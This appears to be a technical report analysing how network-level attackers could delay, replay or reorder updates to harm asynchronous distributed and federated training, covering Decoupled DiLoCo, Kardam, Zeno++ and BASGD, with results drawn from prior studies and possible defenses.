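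The closest evidence on network link delay is still the jamming experiment in *FLINT*, which used small models and ordinary asynchronous federated learning. One short burst of jamming raised an image model's test loss to about 4, and the loss recovered within a few updates. Continuous jamming left it 6.66 above normal. With a second type of model, the loss kept rising for about 15 updates after the jamming stopped, so an operator who looked for the cause at the peak would have found a healthy network. The loss then fell almost to normal, and the final accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 62.8% without jamming.

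## What can an attacker do by choosing whose updates arrive on time?

An attacker who chooses whose updates arrive on time can keep one site's data out of the model while the rest of the run continues normally. In Decoupled DiLoCo, delaying the messages sent back to the sites could instead give one site far more influence than the others. DeepMind tested the system against random failures and uneven hardware but not against an attacker, so the attacks on it described below are deduced from the published algorithm. The measurements come from federated learning, where excluding a few chosen participants did far more harm than excluding the same number at random.

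### How Decoupled DiLoCo merges updates

The server in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* handles the model in pieces. The experiments used 24 fragments, and the server merged one at every step, so each fragment's turn came once every 24 steps. One such cycle is called an interval here. For each fragment, the process is as follows:

1. After every training step, each worker sends the server a short report. It contains the worker's step count and, for each fragment, the number of steps and tokens since the worker last received that fragment from the server.
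2. The server waits for reports from at least K of the M workers. K is the quorum, and most of the tests set it to 1.
3. The server waits a little longer, for a grace window, so that slower workers can join.
4. It pulls the fragment from every worker that has reported.
5. It gives each worker a weight, compares the workers' fragments with the latest shared copy, and merges the differences into one outer gradient.
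6. It applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment to the workers. Each worker overwrites its own copy and resets its two counters for that fragment to zero.

The workers keep training without ever waiting for the server. A worker that misses the grace window gets zero weight in that merge.

The exchange can overlap with two training steps, which limits the length of the grace window:

slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach quorum + time to synchronize)

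The window may use only part of this slack. The slack is 1.2 seconds if a step takes 1 second, reaching quorum takes 0.2 seconds, and synchronizing takes 0.6 seconds.

The weight of each worker is

w = tokens × (tokens / steps) = tokens² / steps

The first factor gives more weight to workers that have processed more data, and the second gives more weight to those that process more data per step. For most of the model, the server then averages the lengths and the directions of the workers' differences separately. Outer gradients from different workers are nearly at right angles, so a plain average of eight would be about a third as long as each one. For the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, the server uses a plain weighted average.

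Messages travel in order between any two machines. Each message carries a vector clock, which lists the latest step that the sender knows each machine has reached. DeepMind uses these clocks to make consistent checkpoints, discard old data and replay a run exactly. The published algorithm does not use them to reject or down-weight old parameters, and it sets no maximum staleness for a worker that keeps running. The only limit is the 24 steps mentioned earlier, which applies to a worker that rejoins by copying its state from a healthy one. A worker that is "interrupted for too long" must also rejoin this way, but the Decoupled DiLoCo paper doesn't define how long is too long.

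### Delaying a worker's reports

If the attacker holds back the reports from worker D, the server merges the other workers' fragments without D's when the grace window closes. With K = 1, the attacker could do this to every worker but one without stopping the run. Each worker trains on its own shard of the data, so nothing D learns from its shard reaches the shared model while the delay lasts.

D would see little sign of trouble. It still receives new fragments from the server, and each one overwrites whatever D has learned in that part of the model since the previous one. These fragments also reset D's counters, so when the attacker lets D's reports through again, they get an ordinary weight that doesn't count the lost work.

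A short, constant delay may not be enough to exclude D. Workers report at every step, and the algorithm does not require a report to belong to the current step, so a report that misses one merge could arrive in time for the next. To be sure of excluding D, the attacker has to keep holding its reports. The attacker also has to let D's TCP acknowledgements through, or the server's messages to D will soon stop as well. The attacker can do this even if the connection uses TLS, because TLS does not hide TCP headers.

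The attacker could instead let D's report through and hold the fragment that the server then pulls. A report contains about fifty numbers plus a clock, while a typical fragment of a 5-billion-parameter model is about 400 MB, so the attacker could tell them apart by size even if they were encrypted. The published algorithm has no timeout for the pull, so the server would wait for D's fragment and the shared model would stop changing, although the workers would go on training separately. A production system probably has a timeout, in which case holding the fragment becomes another way to exclude D.

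The effect of a delay depends heavily on where the server runs. DeepMind splits the server into one part per worker, and all the parts must take part in the exchange that combines their data. The bandwidth estimates assume that this exchange crosses between data centers. In that layout, an attacker who delayed one site's share would hold up the merge for every site. The design relies on the server's parts being stable, and the failure tests remove workers rather than parts of the server.

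### Shrinking the grace window

An attacker can also reduce the number of workers in each merge without targeting particular ones. The window depends on how long synchronization takes, so slowing fragment transfers by one second would cut the slack in the earlier example from 1.2 seconds to 0.2, and more workers would miss each merge.

DeepMind measured the effect of training without a grace window. Four of the eight workers used one generation of chip and four used another, and the slowest was 18% behind the fastest. The researchers added a further 10% variation in speed. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens and tested it on text and image tasks.

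| Quorum and grace window | Goodput | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 8, no window | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| K = 1, no window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| K = 1, with window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the window, the server usually merged one worker's update at a time, and the vision score fell by almost a third even though goodput (the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps) was perfect. An attacker might cause similar damage by spacing out the workers' updates so that each arrived alone, but would need to control most of the links.

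Requiring all eight workers for each merge avoids small merges and prevents the attacker from leaving anyone out. But a single delayed worker then holds up every merge, the weakness Decoupled DiLoCo was designed to remove.

### Delaying messages to a worker

Now suppose the attacker lets D's reports and parameters reach the server but holds the fragments the server sends back. D continues training from its old copy. Its counters keep growing because only a new fragment resets them.

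If every step uses the same number of tokens, tokens²/steps is proportional to the number of steps since the last update. After n intervals without one, D's share of the merge among M otherwise equal workers is

share = n / (n + M − 1)

| Intervals since D's last update | D's share with 4 workers | D's share with 8 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% |
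| 6 | 67% | 46% |
| 12 | 80% | 63% |

The formula has no ceiling, so D's share approaches 100% the longer the delay lasts.

Giving more weight to a worker that has done more since its last update is reasonable if the server has not yet merged that work, but here it already has. D's parameters at the second and third merges still include everything it did before the first, so the server keeps merging the same work with growing weight, even though D is honest and nobody has replayed a message. These merges also pull the shared model towards parameters that D built from an old starting point.

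The distance D has moved adds to the effect. Suppose D has moved three times as far from the shared copy as each of the other three workers. In the embedding layer, where the server uses a plain weighted average, D's contribution is nine times that of each other worker, because both its weight and its distance are three times as large. In the rest of the model, D has only three times as much influence as each other worker on the step's direction, but the step is twice its normal length. These figures assume that D has moved in a straight line, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

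This attack is harder to carry out than silencing a worker. The server's requests for fragments travel in the same direction as the messages the attacker is holding. If both use one connection, TLS and TCP keep them in order, so holding the fragments also delays any request sent after them. The server then receives no parameters from D, so the attack only silences D. To increase D's influence, the attacker needs the requests to travel on a separate connection. Undelivered fragments also accumulate at about 10 GB per interval for a 5-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers, so a long delay could fill the server's memory or trigger a timeout.

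The server could limit D's weight by never counting more than one interval's worth of steps. With four workers, D's share would then stay at 25%, although its old parameters would still slow the model's progress. The server could also use the vector clock in D's messages, which shows the latest server step that has reached D, and leave D out once it has fallen too far behind. That would stop the attacker from increasing D's influence, but the attacker could then exclude D by delaying messages in either direction.

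### Why tests with random failures are not enough

In DeepMind's simulated failure tests, the number of chip failures at each step is random. The largest test had 2.4 million chips, twice as many as in the earlier example. Goodput was 80% with eight workers and 86% with sixteen. A single conventional run achieved 40% if it could continue on fewer chips and 18% if it could not.

These failures hardly affected the finished model. With eight workers, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 on text and 37.3 on vision at the highest failure rate, compared with 54.4 and 37.6 without failures. Most simulated failures removed only part of a worker, but Douillard reports that training also continued when entire workers dropped out and later rejoined.

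If random failures make each of eight workers miss 12.5% of merges, the model still receives 87.5% of the normal contribution from every shard. An attacker who silences one of them removes the same amount of work, but all of it from one shard. Goodput might not fall, because the silenced worker keeps training.

Long absences are also unlikely to happen by chance. If a worker had a 20% chance of missing each merge, independently of the others, its chance of missing ten in a row would be about one in ten million. Real misses are not independent, because failures last longer than one merge. An attacker, however, can keep the same worker out for as long as the delay goes unnoticed.

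In one of DeepMind's tests, extra workers joined and left in a regular cycle that simulated day and night, with little effect on benchmark scores. However, four workers were always available, so the test did not involve the lasting loss of a shard.

The effect of such a loss depends on the data. If the shards are random samples of the same dataset, losing one of eight is much like training on fewer examples. If one site holds the only data in a particular language, or records that cannot leave a country, the other sites cannot make up for losing that site's updates.

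DeepMind's server records which workers took part in each merge, their token counts and any failures, and it can replay the run exactly. An operator could use this record to find a worker that had reported rarely or gained unusual weight. DeepMind also generates artificial records to simulate failures. An artificial record in which the same worker misses every merge would test the silencing attack directly.

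### What happens when chosen participants are missing

Federated learning experiments provide direct evidence that the choice of victim matters. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who could drop messages but not read them, and who wanted the model to fail on one class of examples. In the tests below, 15 participants held examples of that class, out of 60 for the clothing images and encyclopedia text and 100 for the handwritten digits.

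The attacker first had to find these participants. Anyone could join the training and receive the shared model, so the attacker measured after each round whether the model had improved on the target class. Participants who were often present when it improved probably had the relevant data. After 30 rounds, the attacker began dropping their messages.

| Data | Accuracy on target class, no attack | 5 random participants dropped | 5 chosen participants dropped | 10 chosen participants dropped |
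|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia text | 53% | 54% | 6% | 0% |
| Clothing images | 55% | 53% | 38% | 13% |
| Handwritten digits | 80% | 82% | 78% | 76% |

Overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average, so an operator who monitored only that could easily miss the attack. The differences between datasets largely reflect how well the attacker identified the right participants. Of the 15 participants the method picked after 30 rounds, an average of ten were correct for the text but fewer than five for the digits. An attacker who knew from the start which participants to drop could reduce accuracy on the digits to 40% by dropping ten.

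An on-path attacker between data centers would not normally receive the shared model, so it could not use this method. With only eight sites, though, the attacker might not need it, because a site's location or owner may reveal what data it holds. Severi and colleagues give the example of a government that controls a regional network and wants to censor a model that predicts words in a minority language.

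A system that copes well with occasional losses may still be vulnerable to the steady loss of one participant. In *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, blocking the same one of ten devices in every round caused the drop described earlier, from 94.4% accuracy without an attack to 63.1%. When the attacker instead blocked up to two devices in some rounds and none in others, with the same average number of blocked messages, accuracy was 93.5%.

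The best target also depended on the direction of the attack. For messages to the server, the best target was the device with the least accurate local model, probably because its data differed most from the rest, and silencing it reduced accuracy to 84.8%. For messages from the server, the best target was the device with the most accurate local model. The server in this study weighted all devices equally, so the 63.1% result does not include the growing weight that a cut-off worker would gain in Decoupled DiLoCo.

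### When slow participants hold different data

Systems that discard late updates can exclude people even without an attacker. *Papaya* (2021) describes a federated learning system that trained a language model on nearly 100 million Android phones. DeepMind calls many of Decoupled DiLoCo's asynchronous training techniques conceptually similar to Papaya's. In one of Papaya's comparisons, synchronous training either waited for every phone or recruited 30% more phones than it needed and discarded updates from the slowest.

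| Method | Perplexity, all users | Perplexity, users with the most data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, wait for all | 68.4 | 47.8 | 131 hours |
| Synchronous, discard the slowest | 73.0 | 73.2 | 19 hours |
| Asynchronous | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18 hours |

The slowest phones were often those with the most data to process. Discarding their updates made the model about 7% worse overall but 53% worse for the users with the most data. Accepting late updates avoided this bias and took almost no extra time.

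Excluding participants does less harm when the remaining data are similar to theirs. In *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024) gave some kinds of data only to a group of slow participants. With handwritten characters, for example, only this group had the digits 0 to 4. Discarding the slowest updates generally made the model worse on the kinds of data that only the slow group had. The loss was much smaller with posts from the programming website Stack Overflow, probably because posts on different topics use much the same language. In one test, accuracy on topics that only the slow group had written about fell from 25.6% to 24.9%.

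Hard and colleagues point out that giving late updates less weight also biases the model against slow participants. In one of their alternatives, the server adds each late update to a stored total for the round it belongs to. It then applies one of these totals to a copy of the latest model and uses the result as a teacher for other participants. This lets late updates contribute without being applied directly to the shared model, but only if they eventually arrive.

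### Trying to keep every participant represented

Severi and colleagues propose a defense against targeted exclusion in which the server looks for the participants who help most with a chosen class and selects them more often. In one version of the text experiment, dropping five participants cut accuracy on the target class from 87% to 17%, and this defense raised it to 96%. The defense works because other participants hold similar data. In a run with eight sites that all take part in every merge, the server can't select a site more often, and if the excluded site had the only copy of its data, no other site could replace it.

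*Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that stores the latest gradient from every participant and averages all of them whenever a new one arrives, so slow participants keep their full share of the average. Without attacks, this removes the error from leaving participants out. The paper's analysis shows that this error can grow with longer delays if participants hold different data.

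An attacker could make this method replay an old gradient by holding back one participant's messages. The server would then keep applying that participant's last gradient at full weight. As in the earlier replay examples, the stored gradient does not shrink as the model changes.

A second version of the method ignores gradients above a staleness limit. Chang and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated participants, with up to 70% of them dropping out halfway through. Limits between 10 and 50 worked well, but a limit of 1 excluded too many participants, and a limit of 100 or more let in too many old gradients. An attacker can still exclude a participant by delaying it beyond the limit, or make the server reuse an old gradient dozens of times by keeping the delay just below the limit.

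## How does Kardam filter and down-weight stale updates, and where does it fail?

Kardam is a set of rules for a server that runs asynchronous SGD. The server rejects gradients that differ too sharply from the last one it accepted, makes workers take turns, and gives old gradients less weight. These rules should stop a very old gradient from disrupting training. But they do not reliably stop replays, and an attacker who delays enough honest workers can halt training. In tests by other researchers, Kardam also rejected most of the honest gradients.

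Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) presented Kardam in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* as the first asynchronous SGD method to tolerate Byzantine workers. The operator chooses f, the number of Byzantine workers to tolerate out of n in total. The paper's experiments and most of the examples below use n = 10 and f = 3.

### The Lipschitz filter

If the loss is smooth, a small change in the model can cause only a small change in the gradient. When a gradient g arrives, the server compares the two changes:

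K = ‖g − g_last‖ / ‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖

Here g_last is the last gradient the server accepted, x(t) is the current model, x(t−1) is the previous version, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. Damaskinos and colleagues call K an empirical Lipschitz coefficient, after the mathematical term for a limit on how fast a function can change.

Each worker computes a similar ratio from its last two gradients and the two model versions it used for them. The server sorts these ratios from smallest to largest, takes the one in position n − f as its limit, and rejects any gradient with a larger K.

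Suppose the ten workers' ratios are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. The limit is the seventh smallest, 1.2. Suppose also that the last step in the one-parameter model used a gradient of 1.0 and moved x from 1.0 to 0.9.

| Next gradient to arrive | K | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92, from an honest worker | 0.8 | Accept |
| 1.15, from an honest worker with a noisy batch | 1.5 | Reject |
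| −9, from a malicious worker | 100 | Reject |

A Byzantine worker can lie about its own ratio but gains little by doing so. With at most three liars among ten workers, the seventh-smallest ratio always stays within the range of the honest ratios.

The formulas create a more serious problem, which the paper does not discuss. The server divides the difference between gradients by the distance the model moved in one step. A worker divides by the distance between the two model versions it used, which are typically about ten steps apart when ten workers run at equal speed. If most of the difference between gradients is random noise, the numerators are about the same size, so the server's ratio is several times larger than the workers' ratios and the server rejects most honest gradients.

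### The frequency filter

The server also keeps a list of the workers that sent the last 2f accepted gradients. When a new gradient passes the Lipschitz filter, the server adds its sender to the list, which then has 2f + 1 entries. It rejects the gradient if any f workers together account for more than f entries. This guarantees that honest workers supply at least f + 1 of every 2f + 1 accepted gradients, or four out of seven when f = 3.

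In effect, the rule requires any seven gradients accepted in a row to come from seven different workers. Suppose the last six accepted gradients came from A, B, C, D, E and F, and A sends another. If the server accepted it, workers A, B and C would have sent four of the last seven accepted gradients, one more than the rule allows, so the server rejects it. It rejects any other repeat within seven gradients for the same reason.

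Damaskinos and colleagues say the filter is meant to limit each worker to f gradients in a row, but the rule as written allows each worker only one gradient in any 2f + 1. In a footnote, they leave open to what extent the filter is too harsh for asynchronous training, and note that it can force workers into a round-robin schedule, where each waits its turn.

After the server accepts a worker's gradient, that worker must wait until six others have updated the model, and anything it sends in the meantime is wasted. If three of the ten workers stop sending, the other seven must update in a fixed rotation. The run then moves at the speed of the slowest, which gives up much of the benefit of asynchronous training.

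### Why the server must limit something

Damaskinos and colleagues prove that if updates can take any length of time to arrive, the server must limit how many it accepts in a row from one worker. Without such a limit, no scheme can tolerate even one Byzantine worker.

To see why, suppose worker Z is Byzantine and faster than the other workers. Because honest updates can take arbitrarily long, Z may send a thousand gradients before the first honest one arrives. If the server accepts them all, Z can steer the model anywhere. The paper also argues that a scheme that avoided this problem could solve asynchronous consensus, in which machines must agree on a value although one may be faulty and messages may take any length of time. A 1985 proof showed that this is impossible.

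An on-path attacker who works with one compromised worker can create these conditions by holding back every honest update while the compromised worker sends freely. Under Kardam, the server would refuse the compromised worker's second update until six others had got through, so the attacker could stop training this way but not steer it.

The proof assumes that the server has no other way to judge a gradient. In the later method Zeno++, the server uses some data of its own to test each gradient directly, so it doesn't have to limit consecutive updates.

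### How Kardam weights stale gradients

Once a gradient g has passed both filters, the server applies it with a weight that depends on its staleness:

x(t+1) = x(t) − γ(t) · Λ(τ) · g

The dampening function Λ equals 1 for a fresh gradient and falls as τ grows. The operator can choose its shape. The experiments compared two exponential functions with 1/(1 + τ), the rule used by the earlier method DynSGD.

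| Staleness τ | 1/(1 + τ) | exp(−0.2τ) | exp(−0.5τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 45% | 14% |
| 12 | 7.7% | 9.1% | 0.25% |
| 24 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.0006% |

The function exp(−0.2τ) gives more weight than 1/(1 + τ) to gradients up to about 13 versions old, and less weight to older ones.

The server calculates τ from the version number that each worker declares for its gradient. A compromised worker can compute a gradient on version 0 and label it as version 12. If the server is at version 12, it gives the gradient full weight instead of 9.1%, which makes its effect 11 times as large. The server can't detect the false label from its own records, because Kardam sends every version of the model to every worker, and any of them could have used the latest one. An on-path attacker can't change the version number in an authenticated message, so any delay they cause still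 counts towards τ.

The learning rate in the paper's convergence proof can also cancel the dampening. When the server applies one gradient at a time, the formula sets γ(t) to a baseline rate divided by Λ(τ). This cancels the Λ(τ) that multiplies the gradient, so a stale gradient counts in full. With this learning rate, the weights matter only if the server merges several gradients of different ages in the same step. The choice of Λ clearly affected the experiments, so the weights cannot have cancelled completely there. But an operator who used the proof's formula in ordinary asynchronous SGD would get no dampening.

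### What the proofs promise

Kardam's first guarantee limits how many honest updates the Lipschitz filter discards. With no Byzantine workers, the filter accepts a share (n − f)/n of honest updates. With f Byzantine workers, the share can fall to (n − 2f)/(n − f). For n = 10 and f = 3, these shares are 70% and 57%.

The lower figure describes an attack in which three Byzantine workers send gradients that barely differ from the last accepted one. The filter accepts these gradients and instead rejects those from three of the seven honest workers, leaving four honest workers. Neither figure includes the gradients that the frequency filter rejects.

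The second guarantee is that, with more than 3f + 1 workers, the average accepted gradient eventually stays within a certain angle of the true gradient. The sine of that angle is roughly the size of the noise divided by the size of the true gradient. If the noise is half as large as the gradient, the angle is about 30 degrees. The guarantee no longer applies once the noise is larger than the gradient, which may happen late in training. It also assumes that each honest worker's gradient matches the gradient for the whole dataset on average, which is false if sites hold different kinds of data.

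A separate theorem about the speed of convergence adds little, because its bound on the average squared gradient includes a term that does not shrink with more training. The term is (σ√d + KD)², where σ√d is the size of the noise, K is here the true Lipschitz constant of the loss, and D is the size of the region that contains the model. KD alone is already about as large as a gradient in that region can be.

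### The image experiments

Damaskinos and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of images with 100 labels. They used ten workers, set f to 3 and simulated delays with an average staleness of 12. In the main tests, no worker was malicious.

Training diverged without dampening. It worked best with exp(−0.2τ), followed by 1/(1 + τ). The steeper exp(−0.5τ) slowed training because it gave many updates almost no weight. When the researchers increased the delays, 1/(1 + τ) worked better than exp(−0.2τ), whose weights had become very small. Tests on handwritten characters gave similar results. The researchers conclude that an operator can choose Λ to suit the expected delays. An attacker who changes the delays can make the chosen Λ a poor fit.

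The filters rejected 27.9% of gradients when updates were weighted by 1/(1 + τ) and 19.6% with exp(−0.2τ), both below the 30% that the theory allows for the Lipschitz filter alone. These figures are surprisingly low, because if gradients from ten equally active workers arrived in random order, the frequency filter would reject six out of ten for coming from a worker already on its list. Either the simulated workers took turns fairly regularly, or the figures exclude that filter's rejections.

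The gap between the two figures may come from the dampening. A gradient with a small weight barely moves the model, so the server divides by a smaller distance when calculating the next K, and ordinary noise then looks like a sudden jump. At most delays in this test, 1/(1 + τ) gives smaller weights than exp(−0.2τ), which fits the higher rejection rate.

The paper tested only one attack, in which three of the ten workers multiplied their gradients by −10. Kardam rejected every malicious gradient. This attack is easy to catch because it changes the gradient so much, as with the −9 in the earlier example. The paper does not report the model's accuracy or the share of honest gradients Kardam rejected during the attack.

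Damaskinos and colleagues call their attack tests mostly illustrative. They argue that nobody can test every possible attack, so resilience has to rest on mathematical proof. But their proof requires more than 3f + 1 workers, which means at least 11 when f = 3, and they tested with only ten. Their conference poster gives a looser condition, f ≤ n/3, which ten workers do meet.

### Replay

Nobody appears to have tested Kardam against replay, hostile delays or reordering, so we have to deduce their effects from Kardam's rules.

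Suppose the server accepts a gradient from A and an attacker immediately delivers a copy. The copy is identical to the last accepted gradient, so K = 0, the best possible score. The frequency filter still rejects it, because A is already on the list.

The protection lasts only until six other workers have updated the model and A's name drops off the list. If A's gradient was fresh the first time, the copy now has a staleness of 7. Unless the gradient has changed enough for the Lipschitz filter to reject the copy, the server applies it at 25% of full weight under exp(−0.2τ), or 12.5% under 1/(1 + τ).

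The copy also uses up A's turn, because the server will not accept another gradient from A until six more workers have updated. An attacker who always delivers the copy just before A's next gradient can keep replacing A's new gradients with old ones. On an encrypted connection, the attacker usually needs an intermediary that decrypts the traffic.

Compromised workers can mount a stronger attack by copying another worker's gradient. Kardam sends each new version of the model to every worker. In plain SGD, the difference between two successive versions is the last accepted gradient multiplied by its step size. A compromised worker that knows or can estimate the step size can therefore recover the gradient and send it as its own, labelled with the current model version.

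This copy passes every check because it has K = 0, its sender is not yet on the list, and its false label gives it full weight. With f = 3, three compromised workers can copy the same honest gradient one after another, so that one batch of data accounts for four of seven accepted gradients instead of one. If sites hold different data, the attackers could favor one site this way while sending only gradients that honest workers had computed.

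### Delay

Kardam does well against the held-gradient attack that Alistarh and colleagues analyzed. Under exp(−0.2τ), a gradient held back for 100 updates would get about two billionths of its normal weight.

The Lipschitz filter would probably reject the held gradient first. Even if the model had only reached x = 0.20, having just moved from 0.22 with a gradient of 0.22, a gradient held since x = 1 would have K = (1 − 0.22)/0.02 = 39, above the limit of 1.2 in the earlier example.

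The same rules exclude honest workers whose updates arrive late. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the Lipschitz filter rejects some slow workers, such as one still sending gradients from a sharply curved part of the loss after the others have moved on. The filter can also reject fast workers that reach such a part first. An attacker who controls a link can slow any worker on it, exposing that worker's updates both to rejection by the filter and to the down-weighting that can silence a site in DiLoCo-style training.

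The server can reject gradients from honest workers with unusual data even without a delay. In the earlier two-worker example, A's gradient is about −1 near x = 0 and B's is about +1. If the server has just accepted B's gradient and moved the model by 0.1, A's gradient has K = 20. When most workers have data like B's, the server could reject A's gradients almost every time.

An attacker can use the frequency filter to stop training. With ten workers and f = 3, the attacker holds back all messages from four workers. The other six each update the model once. Their names then fill the list, so the server rejects every further gradient they send. Training cannot resume until the attacker lets through a message from one of the four blocked workers.

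In general, an attacker must silence n − 2f workers to cause this. Preparing for more Byzantine workers makes the attack easier.

| Workers n | Byzantine workers tolerated f | Different workers needed in a row | Silenced workers that stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

An attacker who has also compromised three of ten workers can simply have them stop sending. Delaying one honest worker is then enough.

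This is consistent with the paper's theory. In the proof in the supplement to *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, training continues because at least 2f + 1 honest workers update the model. The delayed workers are still honest, and the theory allows their messages to take any length of time as long as they eventually arrive, but an operator with thousands of idle processors cannot wait indefinitely.

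The number f is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker on the network can do, because it limits how many workers misbehave, and one router may carry the traffic of more than f honest workers. In a run across eight sites, the largest f that satisfies the paper's condition is 2, and an attacker who delayed four sites would stop all updates. Kardam's proofs cover ordinary gradients without momentum, so they do not apply to DiLoCo's outer gradients and outer optimizer.

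### Reordering

Order of arrival matters more in Kardam than in plain SGD, because Kardam gives later arrivals less weight. If workers A, B and C all compute gradients on version 10 of the model and all three pass the filters, the later a gradient arrives, the less weight it gets.

| Order of arrival | Share of total weight, exp(−0.2τ) | Share of total weight, 1/(1 + τ) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 55% |
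| Second | 33% | 27% |
| Third | 27% | 18% |

With a weight of 1/(1 + τ), an attacker who always put A first and C last would give A three times as much influence as C. The attacker would only need to delay the messages long enough to change their order.

Reordering can also waste time if the frequency filter has forced the workers into a fixed rotation. Suppose three of ten workers are silent, and the server can accept only a gradient from A next, then one from B. If the attacker delivers B's gradient first, the server discards it and then accepts A's. The server then rejects every other worker's gradients until B computes and sends a new one, so a single swap can stall the whole run for that long.

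### How many honest gradients Kardam rejects

In *Zeno++*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2020) compared Kardam with their own method on CIFAR-10, using ten workers and random delays. With no attack and f set to 2, Kardam rejected 80.6% of honest gradients when delays ranged up to 5, and 87.7% when they ranged up to 10. When four or eight workers multiplied their gradients by −10, it rejected all the malicious gradients, but also 98.5% to 99.8% of the honest ones. With a small language model, it rejected 99.9% of honest gradients even without an attack.

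Under attack, the image classifier trained with Kardam did worse than one trained only on the server's 2,500 validation images. Xie and colleagues "discourage the use of Kardam" for distributed training.

The results under attack do not fairly test Kardam's guarantee, because four or eight malicious workers out of ten exceed its limit of one third. The image test without an attack is fairer, since ten workers with f = 2 meet the paper's condition. In theory, the Lipschitz filter would reject 20% of the gradients in that test. If workers reported in random order, the frequency filter would reject 40% of the rest, for a total of 52%. The mismatch between the server's ratio and the workers' ratios could explain why the measured rate was so much higher. The learning rate was also 0.1, compared with 0.0015 in the original experiments.

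Xie and colleagues partly misdescribe the cause when they write that Kardam assumes honest workers send at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 consecutive gradients the server receives. Kardam does not assume this. Its frequency filter enforces the condition on the gradients it accepts, and rejects honest gradients as a result.

They also object that the server has to know which worker sent each gradient, and a Byzantine worker could give a false identity. This matters less between data centers, where each worker can prove its identity with a key.

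Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, introduced a competing method, BASGD, and counted the updates each of Kardam's filters rejected. They trained an image classifier with 30 workers, three of which multiplied their gradients by −10. The table shows the results for three choices of f.

| f | Different workers needed in a row | Honest gradients rejected by frequency filter | Honest gradients rejected by Lipschitz filter | All honest gradients rejected | All malicious gradients rejected |
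|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10.2% | 41.0% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 17 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 | 29 | 85.1% | 3.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

Kardam rejected honest and malicious gradients at almost the same rate, so its filters did no better than discarding gradients at random. Training did not converge at any value of f that Yang and Li tried. The first two rows are the strongest evidence against Kardam, because both settings meet its condition on the number of workers and f = 3 matches the true number of attackers. The last row shows how strict the frequency filter becomes when almost every worker must take a turn before any worker can go again.

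These results conflict with the other two papers, which both report that Kardam caught every malicious gradient. Differences in how each team implemented the filters could explain the conflict. It could also arise because the server, after accepting a malicious gradient, compares the next arrival with it, which makes honest gradients look suspicious.

The studies also disagree about how Kardam performs without an attack. Yang and Li found that it learned about as fast per pass through the data as ordinary asynchronous SGD and lost only a little accuracy, but took about 30% more time. Xie and colleagues found that it learned clearly more slowly. Both teams were comparing Kardam with their own methods, so a neutral replication would help settle which result is typical.

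Damaskinos and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. Later papers mostly repeat the criticism. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) calls the frequency filter too harsh for asynchronous systems, and *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) notes that Kardam may discard correct gradients under attack.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) adapts Kardam's Lipschitz filter so that workers can check the models they receive from servers that may be malicious. The paper warns that a server could still pass the filter with a carefully designed model arbitrarily far from the correct ones, so it adds a second filter that limits how far the model may move from one step to the next.

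## Do later Byzantine-robust methods resist attacks on timing?

Later methods limit the damage that a single old or repeated update can do, but they do not reliably recognize replays. An attacker who delays enough honest workers can also stop some of these methods completely. Researchers tested the methods against workers that sent false updates, with random delays. No attacker in those tests delayed or replayed an honest worker's update, so conclusions about timing attacks have to come from analyzing the published algorithms.

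### What each method compares an update with

A server that receives updates one at a time has little to judge them by. Kardam compared each gradient with the last one it had accepted and so rejected many honest gradients, but its successors use better comparisons.

Zeno++ (2020) gives the server a small dataset of its own. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, this was 2,500 images kept apart from the training data. After every ten updates, the server computes a trusted gradient v on some of these images. When a worker's gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v, which gives g, and accepts it if

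γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. γ is the learning rate, and ρ and ε set how strict the test is. With the published settings (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1) and a trusted gradient v of length 1, the server accepts any gradient within about 95 degrees of v. If v is shorter than about 0.31, every gradient passes, even one pointing directly opposite v, although rescaling keeps its step short. Under attack, Zeno++ still rejected about half of the honest gradients.

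BASGD, the method in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, also dates from 2020 but needs no trusted data. The server assigns each worker to one of several buffers and averages the gradients in each buffer. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server combines the averages with a rule that resists outliers, such as the median. It then updates the model and empties the buffers. To tolerate r Byzantine workers with the median, Yang and Li recommend 2r + 1 buffers, so that most buffers always hold only honest gradients.

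Two methods from 2024 also compare workers' updates with each other. Catalyst, presented in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, waits until 2f + 1 workers have sent updates computed on the latest model, where f is the number of Byzantine workers to tolerate. It groups these updates by direction and uses the largest group. When a late update arrives, the server checks it against earlier updates for the same model version and, if it is consistent with them, adds it with less weight.

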